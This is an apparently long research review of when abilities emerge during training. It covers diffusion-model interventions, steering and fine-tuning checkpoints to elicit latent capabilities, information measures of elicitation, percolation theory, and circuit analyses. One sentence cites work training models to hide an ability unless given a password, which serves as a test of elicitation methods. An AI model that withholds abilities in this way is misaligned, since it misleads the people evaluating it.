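1. Train a diffusion model on large red, large blue and small red circles, saving checkpoints (copies of the network) along the way.
2. Ask each checkpoint for a small blue circle in the ordinary way. The colours in this dataset are faint, so an ordinary blue has red, green and blue values of about (0.4, 0.4, 0.6).
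3. Ask again, but strengthen "blue" and weaken "large" in the network's internal version of the prompt. This is the latent intervention.
4. Ask again with exaggerated colour values, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), which is far bluer than anything in training. This is over-prompting.
5. Use probes to score the images, and compare the training steps at which the three methods first succeed.

For the latent intervention, let h be the list of numbers into which the network converts the prompt. The researchers find a "blue" direction by converting the most exaggerated blue in the same way, and then measure how much of h lies along it. They do the same for "large". The new list is

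h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large

where h_blue and h_large are the parts of h that lie along the two directions. The researchers tried four values of α, from 0.1 to 4, and four of β, from 0.1 to 1. If the two directions don't overlap, α = 4 makes the blue part five times as large, and β = 1 removes the "large" part completely.

They ran the test on five networks trained with different random seeds. With ordinary prompts, some networks reached almost 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. With either intervention, all five succeeded from about 6,000 steps, around the point where the learning path turns sharply towards the small blue circle. Park and colleagues conclude that learning has two phases. The network first becomes able to combine colour and size, which happens suddenly and at a similar time in every run. It then learns to do so in response to an ordinary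 prompt, which can take much longer.

The comparison favours over-prompting because the researchers tried five colours, including the ordinary one, and kept the best score. Choosing the best of five could raise a score from 50% to 55% by luck, but it couldn't produce consistent success where the ordinary prompt repeatedly failed.

The gap was also large when half the labels were incomplete. Over-prompting produced blue triangles with 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while three of the five runs still failed on ordinary prompts after 2,000. The main experiment ran for 20,000 steps, so those three runs might have succeeded later. In a version with three concepts, ordinary prompts failed on two held-out classes for all 80,000 steps. Park and colleagues inferred from sharp turns in the learning paths that the network could nevertheless combine background colour with the other concepts.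 This is weaker evidence than a successful intervention, because it assumes that a turn always marks a new ability.

### Swapping the embedding module

To find out what the network learns in the second phase, Park and colleagues divided the network into two parts. An embedding module converts the prompt into internal numbers, and a much larger part uses those numbers to draw the image. The researchers replaced the embedding module in earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of the same training run and left the drawing part unchanged.

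In some of the five runs, the combined network responded correctly to ordinary prompts from about the same step at which the other interventions began to work. In these runs, the drawing part could evidently draw small blue circles by then, and later training mainly taught the embedding module to turn ordinary prompts into inputs that produced them. In the other runs, the swap failed. Park and colleagues say that the swap works when the finished network responds correctly to ordinary prompts. If the final embedding module can't handle these prompts in its own network, there is little reason to expect it to do so in an earlier one, so these failures give little evidence about whether the earlier drawing part could draw small blue circles.

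The successful swaps may show only that the earlier checkpoint had part of the ability to combine concepts. Another part is keeping "blue" separate from "large", which the swapped-in embedding module had learned and the checkpoint's own module had not. A good further test would be to freeze the drawing part at 6,000 steps and train only the embedding module. If ordinary prompts then began to work, the drawing part would have needed no more training.

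Baherwani and colleagues carried out a similar transplant in Pythia language models but interpreted it in the opposite way. They took the first checkpoint that completed a prompt correctly and the one before it. They then made the earlier checkpoint use the later one's attention patterns, which determine which words each position draws information from. Changing the patterns of just 16 attention heads, those with the largest individual effects, recovered most of the difference between the checkpoints. The repeated-sequence task required two heads, one that looked at the previous token and one that found what to copy. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the earlier model lacked these patterns and that learning them was the bottleneck.

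### Whether an intervention reveals an ability or supplies it

The same doubt applies to every intervention. A large enough change could make almost any network produce the right output, so success alone doesn't show that the network already had the ability. Three controls help to settle this:

| Control | What it can rule out | Did Park and colleagues run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the intervention before the turning point | that it produces the right image whatever the network has learned | yes, and it failed |
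| Compare different interventions | that the timing depends on one particular method | yes, and they agreed |
| Add random directions of the same size | that any large disturbance would work | they report no such test |

The early failures are the most convincing evidence that something in the network changed, because the same exaggerated blue that worked at 6,000 steps didn't work in a less trained network.

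The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems because the two main interventions are similar. Both push the prompt towards blue, and the latent intervention takes its direction from the same exaggerated colour that over-prompting uses. The embedding swap is more independent, but it worked only in some runs.

The random-direction test matters less for over-prompting, which changes only the colour values. It would be easy to add to the latent intervention. The researchers could replace the blue and large directions with random ones, try the same 16 combinations of strengths, and see whether small blue circles ever appear.

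None of these controls addresses a simpler explanation, that the network's response to colour grows gradually and the interventions amplify it. If blueness is measured as the blue value minus the red value, an ordinary blue scores 0.2 and the most exaggerated one 0.9, 4.5 times as much. A network whose response to colour is a quarter as strong as it should be might draw a red or purple circle for the ordinary prompt and a blue one for the exaggerated prompt. It would then pass the test early even though it was learning gradually.

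If the ability appears suddenly, moderate and extreme exaggeration should start to work at about the same training step, whereas if the response grows gradually, the most extreme colours should work first. Park and colleagues report only the best of the five colours, so their results don't show which happens, but anyone repeating the experiment could plot a separate curve for each colour.

Another test by Park and colleagues is some evidence against the gradual explanation. They had blanked out some labels in training, which let them use classifier-free guidance, a method that exaggerates the prompt's effect on the image by a chosen factor. They argue that if the ability grew gradually, a larger factor should smooth out the sharp turn in the learning path. The turn remained at every factor they tried, and guidance helped with the held-out class only after the turn.

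### Steering language models during training

Steering a language model means adding a vector to its internal activity as it writes, much like the latent intervention. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this on checkpoints of CrystalCoder, after briefly fine-tuning each one to follow instructions. To find a vector for anger, they compared the model's internal activity on pairs of contrasting prompts and took the main direction in which it differed. They added this vector to ten layers and had ChatGPT rate how angry the output was.

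Steering the model toward anger had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. By then, the model could already express anger when prompted to. In the circle experiment, by contrast, the intervention worked before ordinary prompts did. Other emotions became steerable at different times, and the results for sadness, surprise and disgust were still inconclusive at the end of training.

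However, a failure to steer a model is weak evidence that it lacks an ability. She and colleagues used the same steering strength for every concept, whereas Park and colleagues tried 16 combinations. The steering direction may also have been poor. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compared directions extracted from a model's activity with vectors trained to steer it. Across nine behaviours and 18 models, the trained vectors scored 0.68 on average and the best extracted directions scored 0.17. For answering in French, the extracted directions had almost no effect, while the trained vectors scored 0.43.

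### Light fine-tuning of early checkpoints

The closest language-model version of Park and colleagues' test is also by Gröger and colleagues. They used checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, and counted how many of 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai or Bengali, it could be brought to answer in. They compared three methods:

- a prompt containing two example answers
- a shift, which is one trained vector per layer that they add to the model's activity in the same way for every input
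- LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small correction to each of the model's weight matrices, so that the effect can depend on the input.

They trained the shift and the LoRA on answers to 160 questions and tested them on 40 others. A writing system counted if it appeared in most of the 40 test answers. They also split the effect of the LoRA into a constant part, which is its average over all inputs, and a remainder that varies with the input. The table gives the results after 9 billion and 105 billion tokens of training, with ranges over three seeds.

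| Method | 9 billion tokens | 105 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two examples in the prompt | 6–13 | 17–21 |
| Trained shift | 7–8 | 38–41 |
| Full LoRA | 40–42 | 42 |
| Only the constant part of the LoRA | 0 | 37–40 |
| LoRA without its constant part | 0 | 0 |
| Random vector as large as the shift | 0 | 0 |

After 105 billion tokens of training, the model shows the gap that Park and colleagues describe. A constant push brings out about twice as many writing systems as the prompt does, while a random push of the same size, a control that the circle experiment lacked, brings out none. The experiment also tests whether the method fails early in training, and at the earlier checkpoint it mostly does.

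But the size of the gap depends on the prompt. With a different pair of examples, the later checkpoint produced at least 30 of the 42 writing systems. At 9 billion tokens, a plain instruction produced the requested script for none of the 49 writing systems tested, while two examples produced it for 16. An ability can therefore look hidden only because the "ordinary" prompt was a bad one. This problem is much less likely with colour values and sizes.

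The gap between the prompt and the LoRA at 9 billion tokens is even larger, but it probably isn't evidence of a hidden ability. Neither part of the LoRA works alone, and no constant the researchers tried comes close to matching it. They conclude that the LoRA adds something the model still lacks at this stage. In Pythia-12B, a LoRA produced nearly all of the writing systems after only 2.1 billion tokens of training, when the prompt and the shift produced none. Treating successful fine-tuning as proof of a hidden ability would therefore date the ability far too early.

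The shift didn't start working suddenly, either. Between 9 and 105 billion tokens, the number of writing systems it worked for went from 6 to 10, 22, 21, 29, 30, 32, 39 and 41, though each one may still have appeared abruptly. The scoring is lenient, because it checks which script the answer uses and rejects very short or repetitive text but doesn't check whether the answer makes sense.

Gröger and colleagues argue more generally that a constant shift can only bring out what a model already has, because any difference between its answers to two inputs must come from the original network. But their own results show that a shift can also supply information, even if it can't supply a way of processing it. They trained shifts on an arbitrary cipher and an arbitrary table of words, neither of which the model could have known, and the shifts scored 0.80 and 0.86. The researchers accept that the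 shift stored the table and that the ability to use one came from the model.

They also tested whether the model already had the necessary information before any intervention. Models had to classify lists of made-up words by one of six rules, such as the first letter of the list or the number of vowels. For each rule, they trained a probe to read the answer from the unmodified model's internal activity. In four models, a trained shift worked only for rules where the probe could already read the answer. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.98, although this mostly reflects the gap between three rules that worked and three that stayed near chance. On the vowel rule, where the probe failed, a larger LoRA reached 52–55%, compared with 33% for guessing, so it had added something. A similar probe for colour and size at each checkpoint of the circle experiment would show whether the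 information was there before the interventions worked.

### Measuring how much the training taught

Longer training makes the distinction even harder to draw. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to early checkpoints of a language model with one billion parameters. The model attempted maths problems and received a reward for correct final answers, but saw no worked solutions. A checkpoint trained on only 4 billion tokens had an accuracy of about 2% on school-level word problems when given eight examples in the prompt. After reinforcement learning, its accuracy was about 18%. That figure excludes runs that failed to improve, as some on early checkpoints did.

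Bansal and colleagues conclude that training extended what the model could do, even though it learned only from its own attempts. They gave the model 32 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. If training had only made existing solutions more reliable, this score should have changed little, but it rose substantially. The test would miss solutions that were present but very rare, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 32 attempts about 97% of the time.

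Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much a model takes from its fine-tuning data. They point out that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can start with exactly the same score. For n training examples, the excess description length is

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model first trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

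Suppose the examples are yes-or-no questions, guessing gives a loss of 1 bit per question, and the trained model's loss is 0.1 bits. If the loss drops to its final level after five questions, the excess is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 bits. If the drop takes 500 questions, the excess is 450 bits. The small excess suggests that training brought out something the model already had, while the large one suggests that training taught it something new.

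*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several families of language models and finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, often only a few bits from a single example. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model had relevant prior knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters instead. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Neither measure can prove that a particular model already had an ability, because a model can also learn a simple new rule quickly. Researchers can check such methods on models whose abilities they know. For *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to show an ability only after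 receiving a password.

Results also vary with the task. *Amuro and Char* (2024), an early study of fine-tuning at intermediate checkpoints, found that models behaved in two distinct ways depending on the dataset. *EvoLM* (2025) found that checkpoints taken 20 or 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run did consistently worse than models trained from start to finish on 20 or 40 billion tokens. A full training run normally ends with a falling learning rate, which a checkpoint from the middle of a longer run hasn't had, so some of the gain from light fine-tuning may come from completing the training. To measure that part, an experimenter can train a second copy of each checkpoint on ordinary data for the same number of extra steps, with the same falling learning rate.

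## Predicting when the ability appears with percolation theory

Probes, interventions and fine-tuning can show when an ability appeared only after someone has trained the network and saved its checkpoints. Lubana and colleagues tried to predict part of this timing in advance from the training data. They tested their predictions on the invented language, in which a network sees 15% of the valid pairs of entity and property and has to infer the rest. *The Concept Percolation Hypothesis* (Lubana, 2024), an earlier workshop paper, gave a qualitative version of the theory. The full paper adds a formula for how much later the ability should appear when the language has more words.

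### Three conditions for emergence

The researchers call an ability emergent along some axis, such as the amount of data, if three things happen:

1. Performance on a task that needs the ability improves abruptly.
2. Several tasks improve abruptly at the same time.
3. The network learns a regularity in the process that generates the data, and the abrupt improvement coincides with learning it.

Grammar is one such regularity, because a network that has learned it will do better at any task that requires well-formed sentences. If several tasks improve together, they probably depend on something in common, which the researcher has to identify and measure directly. Physicists call such a measure an order parameter. For example, density is the order parameter that jumps when a gas becomes a liquid.

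In the 2024 preprint, the definition required "nonlinear" improvement and a learned structure that is instrumental to the ability. In the final version, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, it requires "discontinuous" improvement and a correlation with the learned regularity. In *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell accept that language models have emergent capabilities but reserve a related term, "emergent intelligence", for systems that use their capabilities ever more efficiently and quickly.

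### Three phases of learning

Lubana and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer on new sentences at every step and averaged results over three random seeds. They distinguish relative constraints (which subjects and objects a verb allows) from descriptive constraints (which properties an entity can have).

| What the network learns | Approximate step | Sentences seen | What happens to the other tasks |
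|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100 | 13,000 | unscrambling puts more words in the right place |
| Relative constraints | 1,000 | 130,000 | soon afterwards, unscrambling and conditional generation improve suddenly |
| Descriptive constraints | 10,000 | 1.3 million | after a slight delay, both tasks start improving again |

The score for relative constraints went from almost zero to perfect just as grammatical accuracy reached its maximum. The loss dropped at the same point, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the jump.

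The researchers also varied the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800. With more properties, the model learned the descriptive constraints later, but the timing of the other two phases didn't change. This is better evidence for the third condition than coinciding curves, because it shows that changing one regularity affects the timing of only the abilities that depend on it.

The third phase is less dramatic than the second. The descriptive score stayed slightly above 10%, the chance level for ten classes, then began to rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. It was about 15% at step 10,000 and eventually reached 30–35%. Lubana and colleagues argue that memorized pairs can't account for this, and calculate a ceiling for a network that only memorizes:

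accuracy = 0.1 + f · min(1, 0.25·B·t·|C| / (|E|·|K|·R·f))

f is the share of valid pairs that training includes (0.15), B is the number of sentences per step (128), t is the step, and R is the number of times the network must see a pair to remember it. |C|, |E| and |K| are the numbers of classes, entities and properties. The factor 0.25 is the share of sentences that describe a property. The paper prints "max" where its own figures require "min". With R = 4, the ceiling is 15% at step 10,000. It cannot exceed 25%, even when the network has memorized every pair in training.

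But this ceiling applies to a test in which the experimenter chooses the pair, while in free generation the network generates the pair itself. If it had memorized a few properties for each entity and used only those, it would pass every time, so a score of 35% doesn't rule out memorization.

The shape of the curve doesn't rule out memorization either. According to the formula, memorization raises the score linearly until about step 30,000, and a linear increase looks like a plateau followed by a sudden bend when time is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

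The likelihoods the network assigns to whole sentences are better evidence. As the network learned the constraints, sentences with valid pairs became more likely and sentences with mismatched words much less likely. Sentences with pairs from the training data ended up only very slightly more likely than those with valid pairs missing from it, whereas a network that relied on memorized pairs should have shown a large gap. These likelihoods are averages that include sentences about verbs, though, so a separate curve for sentences about properties would make the case stronger.

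### How a chain of links leads to an unseen pair

To explain the third phase, Lubana and colleagues draw every entity and every property as a point, and join an entity to a property once the network has seen them together. This gives a bipartite graph, meaning that links only ever run between the two sets of points. Their example has three entities and three properties, with a 1 for each pair that the network has seen:

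| | walk | stoic | ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| lawyer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network has never seen "lawyer" together with "stoic", but "lawyer" is linked to "walk", "walk" to "man", and "man" to "stoic". Lawyers and men share a property, so they may belong to the same class, in which case lawyers can also be stoic. No chain of any length connects "lawyer" to "ring".

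The same reasoning works as matrix multiplication. Let D be the grid of ones and zeros above, and Dᵀ the same grid with its rows and columns swapped. The propagation matrix of order n is

T⁽ⁿ⁾ = (DDᵀ)ⁿD

Each entry counts the routes of exactly 2n + 1 links between an entity and a property, including routes that double back. For n = 1, the result is:

| | walk | stoic | ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 3 | 2 | 0 |
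| lawyer | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entry for "stoic lawyer" has changed from 0 to 1, while "lawyer" and "ring" will stay at 0 however large n becomes.

This rule works only because the classes in the invented language have no properties in common. Suppose the training data also include a man ringing, perhaps at a doorbell. Chains of three links then connect "lawyer" to "ring" and "telephone" to both "walk" and "stoic", so this single exception merges the two classes. To handle exceptions, a neural network would have to use the number of properties two entities share, not just whether a chain connects them. The preprint notes that the number of links needed to tell groups apart in a random network grows in the same way as the percolation threshold, so the prediction might still hold with this change.

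### When the clusters join

Percolation theory describes what happens as links appear at random between points. At first there are only small, separate clusters. Once the density of links passes a threshold, one cluster grows to include a substantial share of the points.

*Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Carlson, 2026) uses the example of a branching tree, where the threshold is easiest to find. Suppose every point has z neighbours and each possible link is present with probability p. A route that reaches a point along one link has z − 1 other possible links to follow, of which (z − 1)p are present on average. Every route eventually ends if this average is below 1, but some routes can continue forever if it is above 1. The threshold is therefore p = 1/(z − 1).

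The calculation for entities and properties takes two steps instead of one:

1. Start at a property that one link has just led to. It could have links to |E| − 1 other entities, and on average it has p(|E| − 1) of them.
2. Each of those entities leads on average to p(|K| − 1) further properties.
3. One property therefore leads to p²(|E| − 1)(|K| − 1) new ones. The large cluster appears when this number reaches 1.

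Solving for p gives the threshold, which for large numbers of entities and properties is

p_c ≈ 1/√(|E||K|)

There are |E||K| possible pairs, so the number of links at the threshold is about √(|E||K|). The derivation assumes that routes don't loop back on themselves, which is reasonable as long as links are sparse.

For one class of the invented language, with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, the threshold is 1/√162,000, or about 0.25% of the possible links, so the large cluster starts to form after 402 links. Ten classes need 4,025 links in total. At the threshold, an entity has four or five links on average, but about 80% of the properties still have none.

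Just above the threshold, the large cluster's share of the points grows from zero in proportion to p − p_c, so the slope changes abruptly but the size doesn't jump. This fits the bend in the descriptive score but not the final version of the definition, which requires a discontinuous improvement. The preprint's word, "nonlinear", does fit, but nearly all learning curves are nonlinear.

### Comparing the prediction with the training curves

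The graph gains links as the network sees more pairs during training. If links accumulate at a steady rate, the number of training steps before the ability appears should be proportional to √(|E||K|), so quadrupling the number of properties should double the number of steps.

Lubana and colleagues tested this by dividing the training step by different powers of |K| and looking for the power that made the bends in the curves line up. They had no practical way to measure the largest cluster inside a network, so they used accuracy, likelihood and similar scores instead.

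| Score | Exponent of \|K\| with 900 entities | With 1,800 entities |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive constraints in free generation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rank of the correct property in unscrambling | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Accuracy in unscrambling | 1.5 | 2 |
| Likelihood of the correct sentence in unscrambling | 2 | 2 |

The exponents were the same with two classes instead of ten as in the first column. Fitting two straight lines to the unscrambling curves and using the point where the lines met gave an exponent of 1.4, close to the 1.5 in the table.

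The descriptive constraints match the prediction, but the test isn't very precise. The largest language had only 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest, so the square-root rule predicts a wait only 1.6 times as long for the largest. The researchers mostly judged the alignment by looking at the curves, and for some scores they rescaled the vertical axis by a power of |K|, which makes a match easier to find. For the average probability of a valid property, any exponent between 0.5 and 1 aligned the curves reasonably well, though 0.5 aligned the bends better when the vertical axis wasn't rescaled.

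The experiments also tested only half of the formula, the part about the number of properties. Under the other half, doubling the number of entities should lengthen the wait by a factor of 1.4. The researchers doubled the number of entities, but they used those runs to check the exponent for properties and didn't measure whether the wait grew as predicted.

They have no explanation for the unscrambling exponents, but suggest that the network also has to learn a mechanism for reordering words, and that this interacts with the complexity of the language. It isn't clear, though, that percolation should apply to this task. To unscramble "has eAdj19 descriptor1496 pAdj7 subj5", a network has to identify "descriptor1496" as a descriptor, but not whether it suits "subj5", because the sentence has only one place for each. If the network had to learn to recognize every descriptor separately, each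 would appear in proportion to 1/|K| and the exponent would be about 1. That doesn't explain 1.5 or 2 either, but since percolation may not apply to unscrambling, the mismatch is probably weak evidence against the theory.

### The gap between the graph and the network

The theory predicts how the moment of emergence shifts, but not the step at which the ability emerges. Each step includes about 32 sentences about properties, so the network has been trained on 4,025 different pairs after roughly 130 steps. The descriptive score starts to rise only around step 10,000, after about 80 times as many steps.

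By step 1,000, the network has been trained on about 30,000 different pairs. In a random graph with that many links, the large clusters contain nearly all the entities and about 80% of the properties. Chains then connect most of the unseen valid pairs, yet the descriptive score is still close to chance. Percolation therefore shows when the data permit an inference, but not whether or when gradient descent will find it.

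Two changes to the theory would bring the predicted moment closer to the observed one. The first is to count a pair as a link only after the network has seen it several times. Lubana and colleagues already assume four times when they calculate the memorization ceiling. The second is to limit the length of the chains, since they note that their mapping is exact only if a network can follow chains of any length. For chains of three links, each class needs about (|E||K|)^(2/3) links, where |E| and |K| are the numbers of entities and properties in that class.

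Each change also alters the exponent, as these calculations for the standard language show:

| Assumption | Predicted step | Exponent of \|K\| | Delay with 2.6 times as many properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sighting, chains of any length | 130 | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| One sighting, chains of three links | 1,000 | 0.67 | 1.9 times |
| Four sightings, chains of any length | 7,300 | about 0.85 | 2.3 times |

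Requiring four sightings puts the transition at nearly the right step but moves the exponent away from the 0.5 that the researchers report. The original theory matches that exponent but puts the transition at the wrong step. Testing a wider range of languages would help to decide between them, because with ten times as many properties, the original theory predicts that the transition takes about three times as many steps, while the version with four sightings predicts about seven times as many.

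Work on filling in missing numbers in a table is some evidence that connections affect what training finds, as well as what can be logically deduced. Suppose each number in a table is the product of a row value and a column value. If the first row is 2, 4 and the second row starts with 3, the missing number must be 6. The three known numbers form a chain like the one from "lawyer" to "stoic". *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024) reports that the solution training finds depends on whether the known entries form one connected graph. In one disconnected case, training minimized the nuclear norm (the sum of the table's singular values) but didn't find the table with the lowest rank, a measure of how simple the table's pattern is. However, these models are much simpler than transformers.

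A single chain doesn't seem to be enough for transformers. The coverage that Chang and colleagues calculate also depends on paths through a graph, and their networks were slow to use paths based on few shared contexts. This supports the version of percolation that requires several sightings.

### Other ways to predict the moment

Several theories link skills instead of words. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) randomly links each piece of text to the skills needed to understand it. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) finds that, in one setting, a large cluster of learned skills appears when the ratio of training texts to skills passes about 1.5.

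*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) assumes that a model can combine two skills if a path joins them in a random graph. If each skill has c links on average, the share γ of skills in the largest cluster satisfies

γ = 1 − e^(−cγ)

A task that needs m skills succeeds if all of them are in that cluster, which happens with a probability of about γᵐ. For a task that needs four:

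| Average links per skill | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of skills in the largest cluster | 0% | 58% | 80% | 94% |
| Chance that all four are in it | 0% | 12% | 40% | 78% |

This combines percolation with the multiplicative effect that Okawa and colleagues described, since performance on harder tasks rises later even though all the skills share one threshold. But the theory is difficult to test, because nobody can count the links between a language model's skills.

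Other theories don't use a graph. In the quanta model, which *Position* (2025) summarizes, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and some skills are much more common in the data than others. A related model derives the sudden gain from the equations of training, where each skill follows an S-shaped curve. If a network learned every pair in the invented language as a separate skill, each pair's frequency would be proportional to 1/|K|, so the wait would be proportional to |K|, an exponent of 1. The reported exponent of 0.5 is evidence against this, to the extent that the experiments can distinguish 0.5 from 1.

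*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies how long a transformer takes to learn to focus on the few relevant positions in its input. This time follows power laws in both the paper's theory and its experiments. Slides by Lampinen, D'Angelo and colleagues on the same work add that learning takes longer with longer sequences and more varied data, and that repetition can make it faster.

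An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by showing a small set of pairs more often than the rest while keeping the total number of sentences the same. In the original percolation model, repeating a pair adds no link, so repetition should delay the transition. If the network needs several exposures to a pair to learn it, or if learning where to attend is the bottleneck, some repetition should make the transition happen earlier.

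Later work has used the percolation idea more freely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that an ability appears if and only if the graph of learned regularities percolates. This avoids the timing problem because the graph contains what the network has learned rather than what has appeared in its training data, but it also means that nothing can be predicted from the data alone. Brill and Carlson use percolation to generate artificial data with a realistic hierarchy, not to predict when a network will learn it. Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, model reasoning as a random walk through a network of concepts that changes during reinforcement learning. They report that this reproduces the training dynamics of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They make predictions about longer reasoning, forgetting and training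 collapse, but not about the first success on a new combination.

*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) points out that theories based on phase transitions often follow a system through time, whereas developers of large models also vary the number of parameters and the amount of data. The percolation formula has no term for the network's size, learning rate or architecture, so it can't predict which of two networks trained on the same sentences will learn the constraints first.

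The three runs on the invented language changed phase at similar times, but the timing varied a lot between the Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues compared. For larger models, the prediction may therefore have to be a range of times instead of a single moment.

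## Finding the mechanism inside the trained network

A correct answer to a new chain doesn't show how the network reached it, because the network may have memorized another chain that does the same thing, as Pruthi and colleagues found. Evidence from inside the network can show whether it memorized a chain or reused its components. If a network reuses its components to compute "F then G", the result of F should appear at an intermediate point in the computation, and the same part of the network should apply G whatever came before. Neither has to be true if the network has memorized the whole chain.

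| Method | What researchers do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Output-layer readout ("logit lens") | apply the network's own output layer at an earlier point | a result is present in a form the output layer can read |
| Trained probe | train a classifier on internal activity | information is present in some form |
| Attention map | record which positions draw on which others | where information could flow |
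| Patching | copy activity from one run into another | the output depends on that activity |
| Isolating a part | run one part without the rest | that part is enough for the job |

With the first three methods, researchers only observe the network. To find out whether the network uses a piece of information, they have to change that information and see whether the answer changes.

### Selecting a function and applying it

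Ramesh and colleagues took a 12-layer transformer trained on 100 chains of bijections in the step-by-step format, and applied its output layer after every attention part and every feed-forward part. The share of correct symbols rose sharply in the last few layers, nearly always just after a feed-forward part. (One caption in their appendix credits the attention parts, but the text contradicts it.)

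Attention maps of 12 layers are hard to interpret, so the researchers also trained a one-layer transformer on 50 chains. For each symbol it wrote, this model attended to the task token for the current step and to the symbol that the function had to change. The pattern was the same whichever functions the chain contained. It also matches the one-layer network in their existence proof, where position codes direct attention to the right task token.

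Ramesh and colleagues conclude that attention selects the function and the feed-forward part applies it. They support this with readouts, attention maps and a proof that such a network can exist, but they did not test it by intervening on the network. The output layer may miss useful work done by attention if the result is in a different format. The one-layer network also had few other places to store lookup tables, and for the 12-layer network the researchers only suspect that the functions are spread over several layers. Patching could test the claim. If attention selects the function, copying its output from a run with G into a run with F on the same string should change the answer for the symbol 3 from 9 (F's table entry) to 6 (G's).

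### One addition module for numbers and variables

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, traced a whole mechanism in a two-layer transformer. Each problem assigns numbers to variables and then asks for a sum, such as f = 17, a = 42, f + 19 = 36. There are 12 variables, and each sum is reduced to its remainder after division by 59.

The researchers withheld about 30% of the 3,481 (59 × 59) pairs of numbers, both as plain sums and with variables in place of the numbers. They also kept certain variables out of one of the two positions in the sum. The network scored 99.4% on the withheld pairs and 99.6% on variables in new positions. Many withheld pairs probably appeared in training in reverse order (3 + 1 for 1 + 3), but this can't explain the result, because networks trained on only about a quarter of the pairs also learned to add the rest.

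The trained network works as follows:

1. In the first layer, each assigned number picks up the name of its variable, and the "=" token picks up the two items to be added.
2. In the second layer, attention from "=" goes to the numbers whose variable names match those items. If an item is already a number, attention goes straight to it.
3. The feed-forward part adds the two numbers.

Just before the feed-forward part, the activity at "=" was nearly the same for b + 4 with b set to 3 as for 3 + 4, while different sums gave different activity. The rest of the computation depends only on this activity, so the network must finish both problems in the same way, which makes the comparison stronger evidence than most readouts. When pairs of numbers were fed directly into the last stage, bypassing the attention that normally selects them, that stage gave the right sum for all but two pairs (99.94%).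 Probes could predict the answer after the feed-forward part but not before it.

The input to each hidden unit follows a pattern known from earlier networks trained on this kind of addition. For numbers n and m, it is

cos(2πkn/59 + α) + cos(2πkm/59 + β)

where k is a frequency and α and β are shifts. This circular representation suits sums that start again from zero after 58.

The researchers had removed the first layer's feed-forward part, which made reuse more likely because there was nowhere else for a second adder to form. The network could still have used separate hidden units for numbers and variables, but the matching activity rules that out.

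Training had three phases. In the first 5,000 steps, the network learned to add plain numbers. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, attention from "=" began to reach the variables and match their names, and accuracy on problems with variables jumped. Until about step 14,500, the network still failed when the variable b came second in the sum. By step 16,000 it had corrected this, and accuracy on variables in new positions had caught up with the rest. The paper is inconsistent about whether training excluded b from the first or the second position. A second run had similar jumps at different times, but the variable it learned late was k.

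Exoo and colleagues also prove that in a simplified network that can already add, one training step on problems with a variable mainly strengthens the link between matching names. Because the network can add, attending to the right number immediately makes the right answer more likely. The proof explains how such a network learns to look up variables, but it assumes that addition comes first.

### Two-step facts and a circuit that forms late

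In the variable task, lookup always comes before addition, so one copy of each is enough. "When was Barack's wife born?" requires the same kind of lookup twice: Barack's wife is Michelle, and Michelle was born in 1964. Michelle is the bridge entity, which the question doesn't name.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, built two-step questions from 2,000 invented entities and 200 relations, with 20 facts about each entity. All 40,000 facts appeared singly in training, but only 95% of them also appeared in two-step questions. This report calls those 38,000 the paired facts and the other 2,000 the isolated facts. An eight-layer transformer had to give the final answer without naming the bridge entity.

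With 7.2 two-step questions per paired fact, the network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it had scored at most 9.2% on new combinations of paired facts. Accuracy on these combinations became nearly perfect only after about 50 times as many steps, a clear case of grokking. Accuracy on combinations of isolated facts stayed at zero even after two million steps.

The delay depended on the ratio of two-step questions to single facts, not on the total amount of data. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. But each paired fact leads to only about 19 others, so at this ratio the training data contained about 95% of all possible questions about paired facts.

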